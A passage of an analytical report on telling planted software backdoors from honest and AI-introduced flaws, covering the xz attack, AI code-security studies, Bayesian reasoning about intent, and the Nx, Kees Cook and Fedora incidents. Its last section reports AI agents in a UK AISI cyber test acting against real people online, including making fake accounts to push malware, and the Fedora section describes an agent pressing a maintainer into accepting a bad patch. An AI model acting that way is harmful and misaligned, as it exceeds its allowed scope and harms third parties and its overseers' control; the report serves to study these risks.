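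Collin judged most of Tan's commits "OK" and found no malicious content in the earlier archives that Tan had created and signed. In *xz backdoor*, a page published under his username, Larhzu (2024), he noted that removing the malicious files from the repository's history would have meant dropping eight commits. Tan had contributed hundreds. Good work of this kind is poor evidence of either good or bad faith, because the attacker needed it to gain control and honest volunteers produce the same thing.

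### What could not have been an accident

A compression library needs damaged and unusual files to test how its software handles them. The project had long noted that many of these files had no readable source, so a new one was unlikely to get a close review. Release archives also legitimately differ from the repository because packaging tools add generated files. An extra script or an unreadable test file would therefore not have proved anything on its own, but the way the two worked together revealed the attack.

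The script in the archives was a modified copy of a standard one. It extracted a concealed program from the test files and added it to the library, but only if certain conditions were met. One was that the library was being built as a Debian or Red Hat package, which Freund suspected was meant to make investigation harder. The added code also appeared to detect some debugging tools. These precautions, like the secret key that locked the backdoor, are very hard to explain as a programming error.

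Early on, Freund noted that no test in version 5.6.0 used the new files, which made them seem to have no purpose except the attack. Collin later weakened this evidence by pointing out that the project's test script automatically picks up files added to the folder containing them. The files' decoded contents were enough to show malicious intent without Freund's observation.

The repair in March is better evidence that whoever was using Tan's account knew what the files contained. Tan first committed a supposed fix for the memory errors, which Cox calls a misdirection. Tan then replaced the test files, saying that the originals contained random data from Tan's own machine and that a fixed starting value would make them reproducible. The new files contained a corrected version of the attack, which was the real fix. An unwitting contributor could have passed on a bad file once, but would not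 have known how to repair the malicious program inside it or had any reason to invent a cover story.

Both compromised archives also carried Tan's digital signature. Collin says that Tan created them and that the malicious trigger was never in the repository, so a provenance record linking each archive to its source might have exposed the difference between them. A signature identifies a key, but the person holding the key may be using a false name.

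### Nobody has identified Jia Tan

The case against Tan's account is strong, but no one has publicly established who used it. The names Tan, Kumar and Ens are not real, according to Schneier on Security's *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened*. Shortly after the discovery, The Intercept (2024) quoted a system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who saw no indication yet of whether a state, a hacking group or a rogue developer was responsible. Several people may have been involved. The deception probably extended far beyond Tan's account and the project's repository, according to *Beneath the Mask* (2025), a paper on detecting malicious contributors.

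Attempts to infer Tan's nationality from the commits went badly. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, counted 676 of Tan's commits in a time zone that covers China and 14 in zones further west. He theorized from those 14 that Tan might work for a particular country's intelligence agency and had travelled to meet its staff. A moderator of the Openwall mailing list reluctantly approved Colomar's message and warned that it could provoke speculation and hatred. Two days later, Colomar reported that he had made a mistake, because some of the recent western timestamps seemed to come from Tan reprocessing Collin's commits in a way that kept Collin's dates.

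The Nightly, an Australian news outlet, later reported that a Chinese citizen, whom it described as a senior official's son, had boasted in an online chat that he was responsible. Schneier told the outlet it was "nice to have an attribution", but the claim remains unconfirmed. Tan's identity was still unknown in July 2026, according to FOSS Force's *The XZ Backdoor Long Con Chronicled in ‘Half a Second’* (2026).

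The proof that the backdoor was deliberate does not depend on knowing who was behind Tan's account, but not knowing limits what anyone can do in response. GitHub suspended both Tan's and Collin's accounts, and restored Collin's on 2 April 2024. Whoever was behind Tan's account was still free to start again under another name.

### Whether "the AI wrote it" would have worked

If the same contributor had appeared in 2026 and blamed a coding tool, the excuse would have fit the libarchive change well, because a model could easily generate the simpler function and a careless contributor could submit the code without reading it. The excuse would have added little for the sandbox error, which already looked like a typo. Jansen's patches would have needed no excuse unless someone had already found the backdoor.

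Blaming an AI model would not have excused the concealed program, even if the model had written every line. Tan would still have had to explain why the code was disguised as test data. Tan might have claimed that a coding agent put it there unasked, but that would mean accusing the agent of an attack, and investigators would then want to know who had the private key needed to use the backdoor.

The release archives are a little easier to explain away. A maintainer who lets an agent package and sign releases could claim never to have looked inside them, which might be believable for version 5.6.0. It is much less believable for 5.6.1, which came after other developers had complained and Tan's account had replied with a false explanation. But an agent that handles bug reports as well as code could have written that explanation too. Freund's argument relied on the committer having discussed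 the fixes, and in 2024 it was natural to assume that a person had done so. If an agent had been answering Tan's mail, those messages would be weaker evidence of what Tan knew.

A coding error cannot explain the Kumar, Ens and Jansen personas. An AI tool could have drafted their emails, but someone would still have had a reason to invent impatient users who pushed for a new maintainer. The messages were in a public archive for almost two years, but they became evidence only after Freund found code that nobody could call a mistake. A saboteur who planted nothing worse than the sandbox error could have left the same messages, and a maintainer who accepted the excuse for the error would have had little reason to reread them.

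## How often AI tools write insecure code by accident

The sandbox error in xz looked like a typo, and a contributor who made it today could blame a coding tool. The plausibility of that excuse depends on how often such tools make similar mistakes. Researchers can measure this in a laboratory, where they know exactly what the model wrote, or in real projects, where they usually have to infer which code it wrote.

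### Laboratory tests

The best-known figure comes from Veracode, a company that sells code scanners. It reported in July 2025 that AI-generated code introduced a security vulnerability in 45% of cases (Veracode, 2025). The company gives language models 80 ordinary programming tasks in Java, Python, C# and JavaScript, and checks the answers for four kinds of flaw. The prompts do not mention security.

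The 45% is the failure rate on tasks "where security is needed" (Veracode, 2026), meaning tasks that give a model the chance to write insecure code. A lot of ordinary code, such as a function that sorts a list, gives it no such chance, so the share of all AI-written code with a flaw is probably lower. Veracode tested only models, so its figure does not show whether human programmers would do better with the same prompts. The company also profits from alarm about insecure code. Vonk (2026) points out in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* that Veracode's October 2026 post rates a mid-tier model with the company's scanner above a top model without one.

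The average also hides very large differences between the four flaws. Vonk gives these pass rates from the two latest rounds:

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Passed, July 2026 | Passed, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | The code protects data with a method attackers can break | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | A database runs a user's input as a command | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | A web page runs a user's input as a program | 15% | 18% |
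| Log injection | A user's input can forge entries in a log | 12% | 12.6% |

Models usually avoid the first two flaws and usually make the other two. Cross-site scripting has a standard remedy, which a model can learn by seeing it often enough. Log injection has no single safe function to call, so the programmer has to trace a piece of input through the whole application to see whether it reaches the log unfiltered. Veracode has seen no improvement on log injection in any round.

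Academic tests give similar results. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, gave four Claude models 26 prompts from LLMSecEval, a public collection that researchers use to test code security. The prompts covered nine kinds of weakness, and each model answered every prompt 20 times in Python. Two automatic scanners found nothing wrong with 54.4% of the first drafts from Opus 4.8, the best of the four, and 30.6% of those from Haiku 4.5, the worst. Scanners miss some flaws and flag some harmless code, so these figures reflect scanner warnings rather than proven vulnerabilities.

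Surikov also had the models repair their own code, using the scanners' warnings and a second model's comments. That raised the share of clean programs to between 65% and 75%, but in 15% to 22% of cases the repair introduced a kind of finding that the first draft did not have. A coding tool asked to fix something can apparently add a new flaw by accident about one time in five, at least on prompts chosen to cause trouble. This matters for judging intent, because a new flaw inside a supposed fix, like Tan's sandbox error, looks suspicious.

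*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025, since extended to June 2026) reviewed 126 studies and found that they reported code that did the wrong thing or crashed more often than code with security flaws. The survey also cites an early test of GitHub Copilot, one of the first widely used coding assistants, in which about 40% of the generated code had vulnerabilities. Veracode's latest failure rate is close to that, but the tasks and models were different, so the similarity does not show that the rate has stayed the same.

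### Whether the newest models do better

AI models' average pass rate on Veracode's code security tests has risen, but not by much. It was 55% in July 2025, still about 55% in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), 56% in July 2026, and 62% in October, when the company tested 18 models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%, and the weakest models scored between 44% and 50%.

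The best score rose by one point in a year, from GPT-5 Mini's 72% on the same kind of test (Veracode, 2025) to the 73%. Veracode (2026) announced the 73% as a record that broke a previous high of 68%, which was GPT-5.5's score in July 2026 according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026).

The six-point rise in the average is also hard to interpret. Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so part of the gain may come from adding stronger models. Vonk also could not reproduce the 62% average from the published breakdowns by flaw type and language. The 18 models' scores average 62.1%, but the scores for the four kinds of flaw average only 50.4% and those for the four languages 52.9%. Veracode may weight its tasks in a way that explains the gap, but Vonk found no explanation in the published material.

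Newer models do not always write safer code. In Surikov's test, Sonnet 5 produced clean first drafts 34.8% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Someone assessing a contributor's claim that an AI tool introduced a flaw therefore needs to know which model the contributor used, and preferably which version. Surikov also cites experiments by Bruni and colleagues in which a short instruction to act as a security-minded programmer cut the rate of vulnerable code from GPT models by up to 56%. An accidental flaw is therefore less likely if the contributor asked for secure code than if they never mentioned security, although neither prompt proves good faith.

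### What researchers find in public code

AI-generated files in real projects have flaws less often than AI answers to laboratory tasks. Schreiber and Tippe, whose results Surikov summarizes, analyzed 7,703 files attributed to AI tools in public GitHub repositories. They found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of the files, with the highest rates in Python. Many of those files probably do nothing risky, while every Veracode task does, so the gap between 12.1% and 45% doesn't show that programmers catch most of the errors. The sample also includes only files whose programmers acknowledged using an AI tool, which a person with something to hide might not do.

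To get around that problem, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, tried to recognize AI-written code from the code itself. They collected changes made between January 2022 and mid-2025 in the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories, along with more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs (entries in the public vulnerability catalogue). They combined five existing detectors of AI-written text into one and used it to label each piece of code as written by a human or by AI.

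The detector was right 71.8% of the time on a test set that was half human-written and half AI-written. It caught 72.2% of the AI-written files, so it also labelled about 29% of the human-written ones as AI. That error rate is high enough to undermine many of the results. Wang and colleagues report that AI wrote 25.4% of Java files and 45.4% of TypeScript files. If the detector had the same error rate in these repositories, it would have labelled about 29% of Java files as AI even if people had written all of them.

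Their estimate that AI contributed 60% to 68% throughout 2022 is even less plausible, because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. They attribute the high figure mainly to how efficiently and accurately AI handled tasks with plenty of training data, such as completing functions and translating code. False alarms are a much more likely explanation. The human code in the test set dated from 2008 to 2010, so the detector may do worse on modern human code, which nobody can now assume is free of AI.

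The paper is also inconsistent about whether AI makes software safer overall. Its comparison by language shows AI introducing a larger share of vulnerabilities than it fixes in every language, by 0.4 percentage points in Rust and 7.6 in C#. But its timeline shows AI fixing more than it introduces for most of the period.

### Counting vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* looks for published vulnerabilities that were introduced with AI tools. Its name refers to "vibe coding", the practice of having an AI write a program and accepting the result with little or no reading. For each vulnerability, the researchers find the commit that fixed it and trace the repaired lines to the commit that introduced them. They check that earlier commit for signs of an AI tool, such as a named AI co-author or a bot's email address. A language model then judges whether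 the earlier commit actually caused the flaw.

The monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The project's own page lists 78 cases from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, 43 of them rated critical or high severity.

Those 78 came from 46,831 security advisories, but that ratio, fewer than two in a thousand, is not a reliable estimate of the share of vulnerabilities AI causes. The researchers could trace a fix for only 24% of the advisories. Among those, Vibe Security Radar can detect AI involvement only when the AI tool left an explicit signature in the commit. Many tools leave none, and a contributor can delete the signature or paste code from a chat window that never added one.

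In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, described OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with more than 300 security advisories. It seems to be largely AI-written, but someone had stripped out most of the traces, so the team could confirm only about 20 cases. From projects like this, Zhao estimated that the true total was probably 5 to 10 times the 74 cases confirmed at that point, or 370 to 740. The estimate is an informed guess from a few projects, and the multiplier could be very different elsewhere.

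The steep rise in early 2026 may have causes other than AI tools writing less secure code. People were using coding agents more, and some agents sign their commits by default, which makes their mistakes easier to count. Researchers were also finding more vulnerabilities of every kind. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, recorded a large jump in new vulnerability reports around 7 April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find security flaws by itself. Anthropic's partners had been using the model before then, so it may also have raised the March figures.

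These counting problems affect any estimate of how much of a project's insecure code came from AI. Researchers in a laboratory know who wrote the code, but they study artificial tasks. Those who study real work in repositories must rely on labels that miss most AI-written code or on detectors that misclassify human code as AI-written.

### How AI flaws compare with human ones

Wang and colleagues used the standard severity scale, which runs from 0 to 10, to compare the vulnerabilities their detector attributed to AI with those it attributed to people.

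| Measure | Labelled AI | Labelled human |
|---|---|---|
| Median severity | 7.00 | 7.10 |
| Mean severity | 6.77 | 6.69 |
| Exploitable over a network | 86.8% | 80.8% |
| Exploitable only with local access | 6.8% | 11.4% |

The difference in severity between the flaws attributed to AI and those attributed to humans was not statistically significant (p = 0.091). AI and human flaws may be equally serious, but a poor detector would produce the same result by mixing the two groups. The detector attributed fewer than a quarter of the vulnerabilities to AI. Its false alarms alone should have produced more than that even if humans had written all the code. Many of the supposed AI flaws could therefore be human ones.

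The difference in how often flaws can be attacked over a network is more informative, because random labelling errors tend to shrink a gap rather than create one. Even so, the difference may reflect what people use AI for. Flaws in web applications can usually be attacked over a network whoever wrote them, and AI's share of flaws was especially high in C# and PHP, which programmers often use for the web.

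The types of flaw also differed. About 62.7% of the leading AI-related weaknesses involved checking or encoding input, and 20.6% involved careless use of risky functions. Only 9.6% involved access control, the rules for who may do what. Wang and colleagues conclude that models repeat insecure patterns from their training data and seldom make deeper errors of logic. They also found nearly identical insecure code in unrelated projects, which they attribute to the projects using the same models.

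The Georgia Tech list includes several access-control flaws introduced by AI tools, which makes it easier to blame AI for a flaw that lets strangers in. In one of the ten most recent entries, anyone could register as an administrator of a video application without logging in. In two others, both in OpenClaw, a list of permitted users let everyone in when it was empty, and a check trusted a display name that users could change themselves. All three flaws came from commits with the signature of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Half of the ten entries concern OpenClaw, so they can't show how common such flaws are, but they show that an AI tool can produce the slightly wrong authentication that Aitel had in mind when he described bugdoors.

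Some AI mistakes are easier to recognize than others. A model may refer to a function or object that does not exist, which a person who knew the code would be unlikely to do. Gao and colleagues cite a survey in which 34 practitioners and researchers found most bugs in AI-written code easy to identify. The hard ones were misunderstandings, unchecked assumptions and forgotten edge cases, which also most resemble human errors. A forgotten edge case can stay in a program for years, whereas an invented function usually makes it fail at once.

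### The Nx attack

In August 2025, a flaw that an AI tool had reportedly written enabled an attack on Nx, a popular build tool for JavaScript projects. According to the project's security advisory, its team merged an automated workflow on 21 August that checked the titles of incoming pull requests. The workflow treated the title as part of a command and ran with more permissions than an outsider's pull request normally gets, so a stranger could run commands on the project's systems by opening a pull request.

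The Nx team removed the workflow from the main branch after a public warning, but a copy remained on an older branch. Attackers used that copy to steal Nx's token for publishing packages on npm. On 26 August they released malicious versions of the packages, which collected passwords and keys from developers' machines and tried to use AI tools installed there to search for more.

The project treated the workflow as its own mistake, not as sabotage. Reports that an AI wrote the lines do not establish what the developer asked for or how carefully anyone read the output, so they cannot show whether the reviewer was careless or unlucky.

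In an open-source project, quick exploitation of a flaw is weak evidence that the attackers planted it. This attack came only five days after the flaw appeared, but the workflow and the warning were both public, so a stranger could have found and used the flaw. The timing would be stronger evidence if the flaw had been difficult to find, or if logs connected the attackers to the person who submitted it.

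A saboteur who had planted the workflow and then passed it to the attackers could also have blamed the AI tool. The code would have supported that explanation because it did a useful job and its flaw was a failure to handle input safely, the kind of error that models made most often in both Veracode's tests and the sample from Wang and colleagues.

### Telling a tool's mistake from a planted flaw

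The excuse that an AI wrote a flaw is more believable for some flaws than for others. In Veracode's latest round, models failed about 87% of the log injection tasks but about 13% of the cryptography tasks. The use of an AI tool is therefore enough to explain a log injection flaw. A model could also have chosen a weak cryptographic method, but an investigator has more reason to ask why the contributor's tool did so when most would not have.

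These rates apply only to tasks like the ones in the test. An investigator who knows the model and the request can get better evidence by giving the model the same request several times. Surikov's experiment suggests that this could work, because repeated runs of a given prompt ended in the same verdict about 81% of the time, though those verdicts came after the repair stage. If the flaw keeps coming back, that supports the excuse that the AI introduced it. If it never appears, the excuse is weaker, but a rare mistake may not recur in ten attempts. Neither result would show whether the contributor noticed the flaw before submitting it.

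Severity does little to distinguish sabotage from accident. A saboteur would presumably want a serious flaw, but the median vulnerability in both of Wang and colleagues' groups is already rated high on the standard scale. Reach doesn't help much either, since most flaws in each group can be exploited over a network.

None of these studies compares AI errors with flaws that someone is known to have planted. Veracode and Surikov examined only code written by models. Wang and colleagues and the Georgia Tech team sorted vulnerabilities by apparent author and did not examine intent. They would count a planted flaw as an AI error if the commit named an AI tool or the code resembled a model's work, and as a human error otherwise.

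Investigators can currently estimate how often a model makes a particular mistake, but not how often a saboteur would choose the same one. Researchers could fill this gap with a blind test, which the underhanded-code contests lacked, asking reviewers to sort deliberate flaws from models' accidental ones.

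## What a rise in honest errors does to the case against a suspicious one

A suspicious-looking flaw is evidence of sabotage only if saboteurs produce such flaws more often than honest programmers do. The strength of the case also depends on how many planted flaws and honest errors there are overall. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines these quantities.

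### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds:

odds of a planted flaw = base odds × likelihood ratio

The base odds are the number of planted flaws divided by the number of honest errors. They are another way of writing the base rate, the share of all flaws that are planted, before anyone knows anything about the flaw in question. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is for a planted flaw than for an honest error:

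likelihood ratio = P(evidence | planted flaw) ÷ P(evidence | honest error)

The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 1 are 50% and odds of 4 are 80%. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

People who suspect sabotage often consider only the top half of the ratio, which is how likely a saboteur would be to write the suspicious code. When Apple's repeated line came to light, Schneier (2014), in *Was the iOS SSL Flaw Deliberate?*, wrote that he had "no idea" whether someone had planted it, but that he would have planted a flaw exactly that way. That is a reason to think a saboteur might write such a line, but it leaves out how often programmers repeat a line by accident. Several of his readers, including a developer of BitKeeper, the system the Linux kernel project used in 2003, replied that this happens easily when software merges two people's edits.

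Steve Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, took a different view of the top half of the ratio in *Speculation About Goto Fail* (2014). He argued that a leading intelligence agency would not waste hard-won access to Apple's code on an error so easy to spot. He thought the flaw was probably an accident, but that if it was an attack, it came from a moderately capable government with a few targets in mind. The top half therefore depends on which saboteur the investigator imagines, since a clumsy error rules out only skilled ones.

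### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a body of software contains 10 planted flaws and 10,000 honest errors, so the base odds that a flaw was planted are 1 to 1,000. Suppose also that a suspicious feature, such as a check with no evident purpose, appears in half of the planted flaws and 1% of the honest errors, which gives a likelihood ratio of 50.

An investigator who collects every flaw with that feature will have 5 planted flaws and 100 honest errors, so the probability that any one of them is planted is 5 in 105, or about 4.8%. Each flaw is far more likely to be an accident, even though a planted flaw is fifty times more likely than an honest error to have the feature.

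AI tools can lower that figure by *dilution*, meaning more honest errors for each planted flaw. If there are 50,000 honest errors and still 10 planted flaws, the investigator finds the suspicious feature in 5 planted flaws and 500 honest errors, so the probability that any one of these was planted falls to about 1%. The feature is as good a sign of sabotage as before, but it now appears in many more honest errors.

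A separate effect, *resemblance*, makes honest errors look like planted ones more often. If AI tools write so many pointless checks that 5% of honest errors now contain one, the likelihood ratio drops from 50 to 10. The investigator then collects 2,500 honest errors along with the same 5 planted flaws, so the probability that any one of them was planted is about 0.2%.

The investigator may also find evidence outside the code, such as a lie by the contributor about what the change was for. If a saboteur is 1,000 times more likely to tell such a lie than someone who made a mistake, the lie multiplies the odds of sabotage by 1,000 in each case.

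| Invented case | Planted : honest | Ratio for the code | Probability from the code alone | With evidence outside the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI tools | 10 : 10,000 | 50 | 4.8% | 98% |
| Dilution | 10 : 50,000 | 50 | 1.0% | 91% |
| Dilution and resemblance | 10 : 50,000 | 10 | 0.2% | 67% |

The last column is encouraging for investigators who have such evidence, but somebody has to look for it. If each contributor introduced one flaw, finding the same five planted flaws would mean investigating 105 contributors in the first case and 2,505 in the last. Few projects could do that, so the number of people to check may protect a saboteur more than being believed does.

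Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once the investigator knows whether the flaw was planted. If the code is strange, a strange explanation for it may add little further evidence.

Dilution occurs only if honest errors increase faster than planted flaws. If AI helps saboteurs plant five times as many flaws, matching the rise in honest errors, the base odds stay at 1 to 1,000. The effect would reverse if coding tools came to make fewer mistakes than the people they replace.

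### Real counts of malicious code

GitHub's *The 2020 State of the Octoverse* (2020) came closer than most sources to measuring a base rate. In a random sample of 521 security advisories, GitHub found that 17% concerned explicitly malicious behavior, mostly in npm packages. But few people used those packages, and they accounted for only 0.2% of the alerts GitHub sent to developers. The base odds of malice are therefore about 1 to 5 for an advisory and 1 to 500 for an alert.

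Neither figure applies to disguised flaws. GitHub counted cases of explicit malice and acknowledged in its report that a good backdoor can be indistinguishable from an ordinary mistake. Any such backdoor in the sample would have been among the other 83%.

More recent totals are even less suitable for estimating how often a bug is sabotage. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* reports that GitHub published 4,101 reviewed advisories and 7,197 malware advisories in 2025. The malware advisories cover clearly malicious packages, many from large campaigns, rather than bugs that might be mistakes, so comparing the two totals would wrongly suggest that any given bug is more likely to be sabotage than not.

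The true base rate for bugdoors is therefore unknown. Investigators can use Bayes' rule to judge whether a piece of evidence favors sabotage or honest error, and roughly how much it matters compared with another, but they can't yet use it to calculate a trustworthy probability that a real flaw was deliberate.

### When one tool repeats the same error

Three similar flaws from one contributor are much stronger evidence of sabotage than one if the flaws are independent. If each has a likelihood ratio of 10, the combined ratio is 1,000. But if the contributor uses a coding tool that regularly makes this error, an honest user who submitted the first flaw would be expected to submit the second and third too. Their ratios are then close to 1, and the total stays near 10.

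Gao and colleagues report that different models tend to produce different patterns of bugs, so a contributor who always uses one model will tend to repeat that model's mistakes. This makes repeated errors weaker evidence of sabotage. An investigator can check whether other people who use the same tool submit the same error. Repetition is stronger evidence if they don't, or if the contributor's flaws differ in kind but all give access to the same system.

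Linux kernel developers ran into this problem in 2025 with an ordinary tool. Kees Cook, a kernel maintainer, asked Linus Torvalds to accept four commits. Torvalds noticed that Cook's repository also contained altered copies of many other commits, some naming Torvalds as the committer. *Hardening fixes lead to hard questions* (Corbet, 2025) reports that Torvalds accused Cook of having "actively maliciously modified" the repository and asked for Cook's account to be disabled. On the Linux kernel mailing list (2025), Torvalds wrote that the change "almost has to be intentional", partly because it affected so many commits.

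Cook had altered all the commits with a single command. He was using b4, a tool that adds reviewers' approvals to existing commits, and missed its warning that it was about to rewrite 39 of them. Because one mistake caused all the alterations, their number added almost nothing to the evidence of intent.

### Honest people under suspicion

Cook cleared himself by recreating the faulty repository step by step from the log that the version-control system Git kept on his own machine. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who maintains b4 and had disabled the account, replied on the Linux kernel mailing list that he was "100% convinced" there had been no malicious intent. He restored the account, and Torvalds accepted a corrected request on 1 June.

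Torvalds created Git, so he was better placed than almost anyone to know what could go wrong with it. One reader of Corbet's article was not surprised that an accident had fooled him anyway. Torvalds could not think of an innocent way to produce such a repository and took that as a sign that there was none. In terms of Bayes' rule, he put the probability of an innocent process producing that repository, the bottom half of the ratio, too close to zero. Maintainers who learned from human programmers what honest mistakes look like could easily make the same error with code from an AI tool they have never used.

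Dilution and resemblance should make maintainers slower to accuse. In the invented example, a project that expelled everyone whose flaw had the suspicious feature would lose 100 honest contributors to remove 5 saboteurs. With more errors and closer resemblance, it would lose 2,500 honest contributors. Even with the strong evidence from outside the code, one accusation in three would be wrong.

Disabling Cook's account while someone checked was defensible because a real attacker could have done more damage, although Corbet points out that it also stopped Cook from fixing the problem. The public charge of malice was harder to undo, since speculation about a supply-chain attack had already spread online. Cook was also fortunate to have a log, as a contributor whose coding tool kept no history might have had no evidence to offer.

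### The argument that AI adds cover

Some writers think AI will make disguised sabotage much more common. According to a FastCode article discussed in Techdirt's *Why Powerful But Hard To Detect Backdoors Could Become A Routine Problem*, AI makes attacks like the one on xz easier to carry out and harder to spot. A language model could quickly supply the kind of legitimate patches that earned Jia Tan the project's trust. If they are right, the higher base odds of sabotage would partly offset dilution, and a suspicious flaw would deserve more suspicion than the rise in honest errors alone would suggest.

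AI may also spread responsibility until nobody has any. The Context's *An AI Agent Ran Amok in Fedora* (2026) argues that the real danger is that nobody is accountable for an agent's contributions. SecureFlag's *Who Is Accountable for What AI Coding Produces?* (2026) disagrees, arguing that accountability has moved up to the organization that ships the code. That rule can work for a company, but an open-source project run by one volunteer has no management above it. Even in a company, the rule doesn't help establish whether an individual employee acted deliberately.

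Java Backend Technology's *When AI Becomes the Suspect*, a secondhand account, reports that a cryptocurrency company lost money to a wallet whose address was written into an employee's code. The employee blamed AI. Investigators thought human sabotage more likely because, in their experience, a model was unlikely to insert such an address by itself. If the account is accurate, the excuse failed because the supposed error sent money to a particular person. The article also describes a case in which ChatGPT gave a programmer code that sent a private key to a phishing site, so even a flaw that serves a specific criminal may not have come from the person who submitted it.

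The closest experimental evidence comes from outside software. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which people rolled a die in private and were paid more for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Honesty fell to about 75% when they had to give a machine an exact rule for what to report, and to about 15% when they only had to set a dial between accuracy and profit, which let them get the machine to cheat without explicitly telling it to.

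However, people usually direct coding agents in ordinary language, and in that version of the experiment Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked other humans to. Many human assistants refused to cheat, while three of the four models tested, all now old, complied with 98% of requests for full cheating and the fourth with 79%. The stakes were only a few cents. The experiment suggests that a vague instruction makes dishonesty easier for the person giving it. It does not show that the dishonesty becomes harder to prove, because it did not test whether anyone else would have believed the excuse.

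### The argument that it adds little

Saboteurs could blame honest error long before AI tools existed. Tom Parker, whose firm simulated supply-chain sabotage for its clients, concluded in Dark Reading's *Supply Chain Woes* that a customer's security review could not be expected to catch a well-made, plausibly deniable bug. He still thought that the flaws researchers had recently found in Huawei equipment were probably the result of poor process. Finite State called the best intentional backdoors "100% deniable". If that is true, finding one was already no evidence of sabotage over error (a likelihood ratio of 1), and AI cannot weaken that evidence further.

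This is a good objection when applied to expert saboteurs. AI authorship would mainly help less skilled ones, whose flaws used to look deliberate but now look like something a coding tool might write. How much it helps them depends on how often AI errors look like planted flaws, which no known study has measured.

The FastCode article also drew sceptical replies on the Linux news site LWN. In *"AI" alarmism*, a reader called valderman (2025) doubted that a language model could write even one solid commit, let alone months of them. That doubt now looks wrong, since coding agents do much of the work at leading AI companies. Another reader in the same thread expected attackers to use AI mainly to wear maintainers down with poor contributions. In *Six degrees of separation*, johnfrombluff (2025) called the article sensationalist but admitted that people might soon lose the ability to recognize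 AI-written code and messages. He suggested that maintainers accept changes only from people vouched for by others they trust.

LWN reader jafd (2025), in *silly premise*, stressed that a decisive part of the xz attack was never in the public history. Another reader, zwol (2025), replied that most of the attack was public, and that an overworked maintainer might have accepted the rest into the repository too. Zwol's point is more worrying for investigators, because if the whole attack had been in the repository, they would have had no mismatch between archive and repository to find.

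The strongest support for the sceptics is that evidence outside the code has repeatedly shown whether a flaw was deliberate when the code could not. In the Apple case, Schneier expected that the company could trace the repeated line to a particular login and would then quickly know whether it was an error. One reader objected that someone might have stolen the login, so the trace would have provided only a lead. *Architectures of Error*, a 2025 paper, argues that human programmers can intend to deceive, while an AI model produces vulnerable code as an unintended side effect of its training. That may be true of ordinary coding mistakes, but flaws with different causes can look the same in the code, so an investigator still needs to know what the person asked the model for.

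AI tools can leave evidence of intent, because a saboteur who uses one has to type a prompt, which may survive if the tool keeps a history. Writing the flaw by hand would leave no such record. But a maintainer who has only a pull request cannot demand to see what is on a stranger's computer.

### When conduct is ambiguous too

An incident at Fedora, a Linux distribution, suggests AI can also weaken evidence outside the code. In May 2026 a contributor's account began closing other people's bug reports and submitting incorrect AI-written fixes. When a maintainer objected, the account kept replying with AI-written arguments until the maintainer gave in, according to Linuxiac's *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns*. The Context reports that the resulting patch shipped in a stable release of Fedora's installer.

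The account's owner then said that someone had stolen his credentials and that he had not run the AI system. Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance at Fedora, passed this on to Fedora's mailing list (2026) and asked for help reviewing everything the account had done. Some readers of a forum thread, *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere*, thought the facts pointed to the early stage of an attack like xz, while others thought the same facts pointed to a stolen account or a personal mishap.

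Grith, a company blog, used the case to argue that an agent can do this kind of damage "without a single malicious instruction anywhere in the loop". That is possible, but if the owner's account is true, someone stole his credentials, and nobody has established what that person told the agent to do.

In the xz case, persistent pressure on a tired maintainer was evidence of a plan because someone had to keep writing the messages. An AI agent can keep pressing for a bad patch without anyone planning sabotage, so such pressure should now get a lower likelihood ratio. If the evidence outside the code in the invented example had a ratio of 100 instead of 1,000, the probability of sabotage in the last case would be about 17% instead of 67%.

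## When a model or an agent is the source of the harmful code

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Unlike in the Fedora case, the people running the agent had its instructions and messages, and none of them had asked for an attack.

### An attack that nobody ordered

The agent was taking a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that measures what advanced AI models can do. Its task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran this kind of challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations on the live internet, for a total of 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

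Most of the 19 belonged to one long effort by one agent, so the total overstates how widespread the trouble was. Still, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, more than one in five.

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, because it wanted to see the most the models could do. It had not told them to leave real people alone. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in some runs a mistake in the instructions also put the intended route off limits, which made the challenge very hard or even impossible to solve within the rules. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks push agents toward breaking rules, but it does not think this fully explains what happened, since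 some agents went out of bounds even with the correct instructions.

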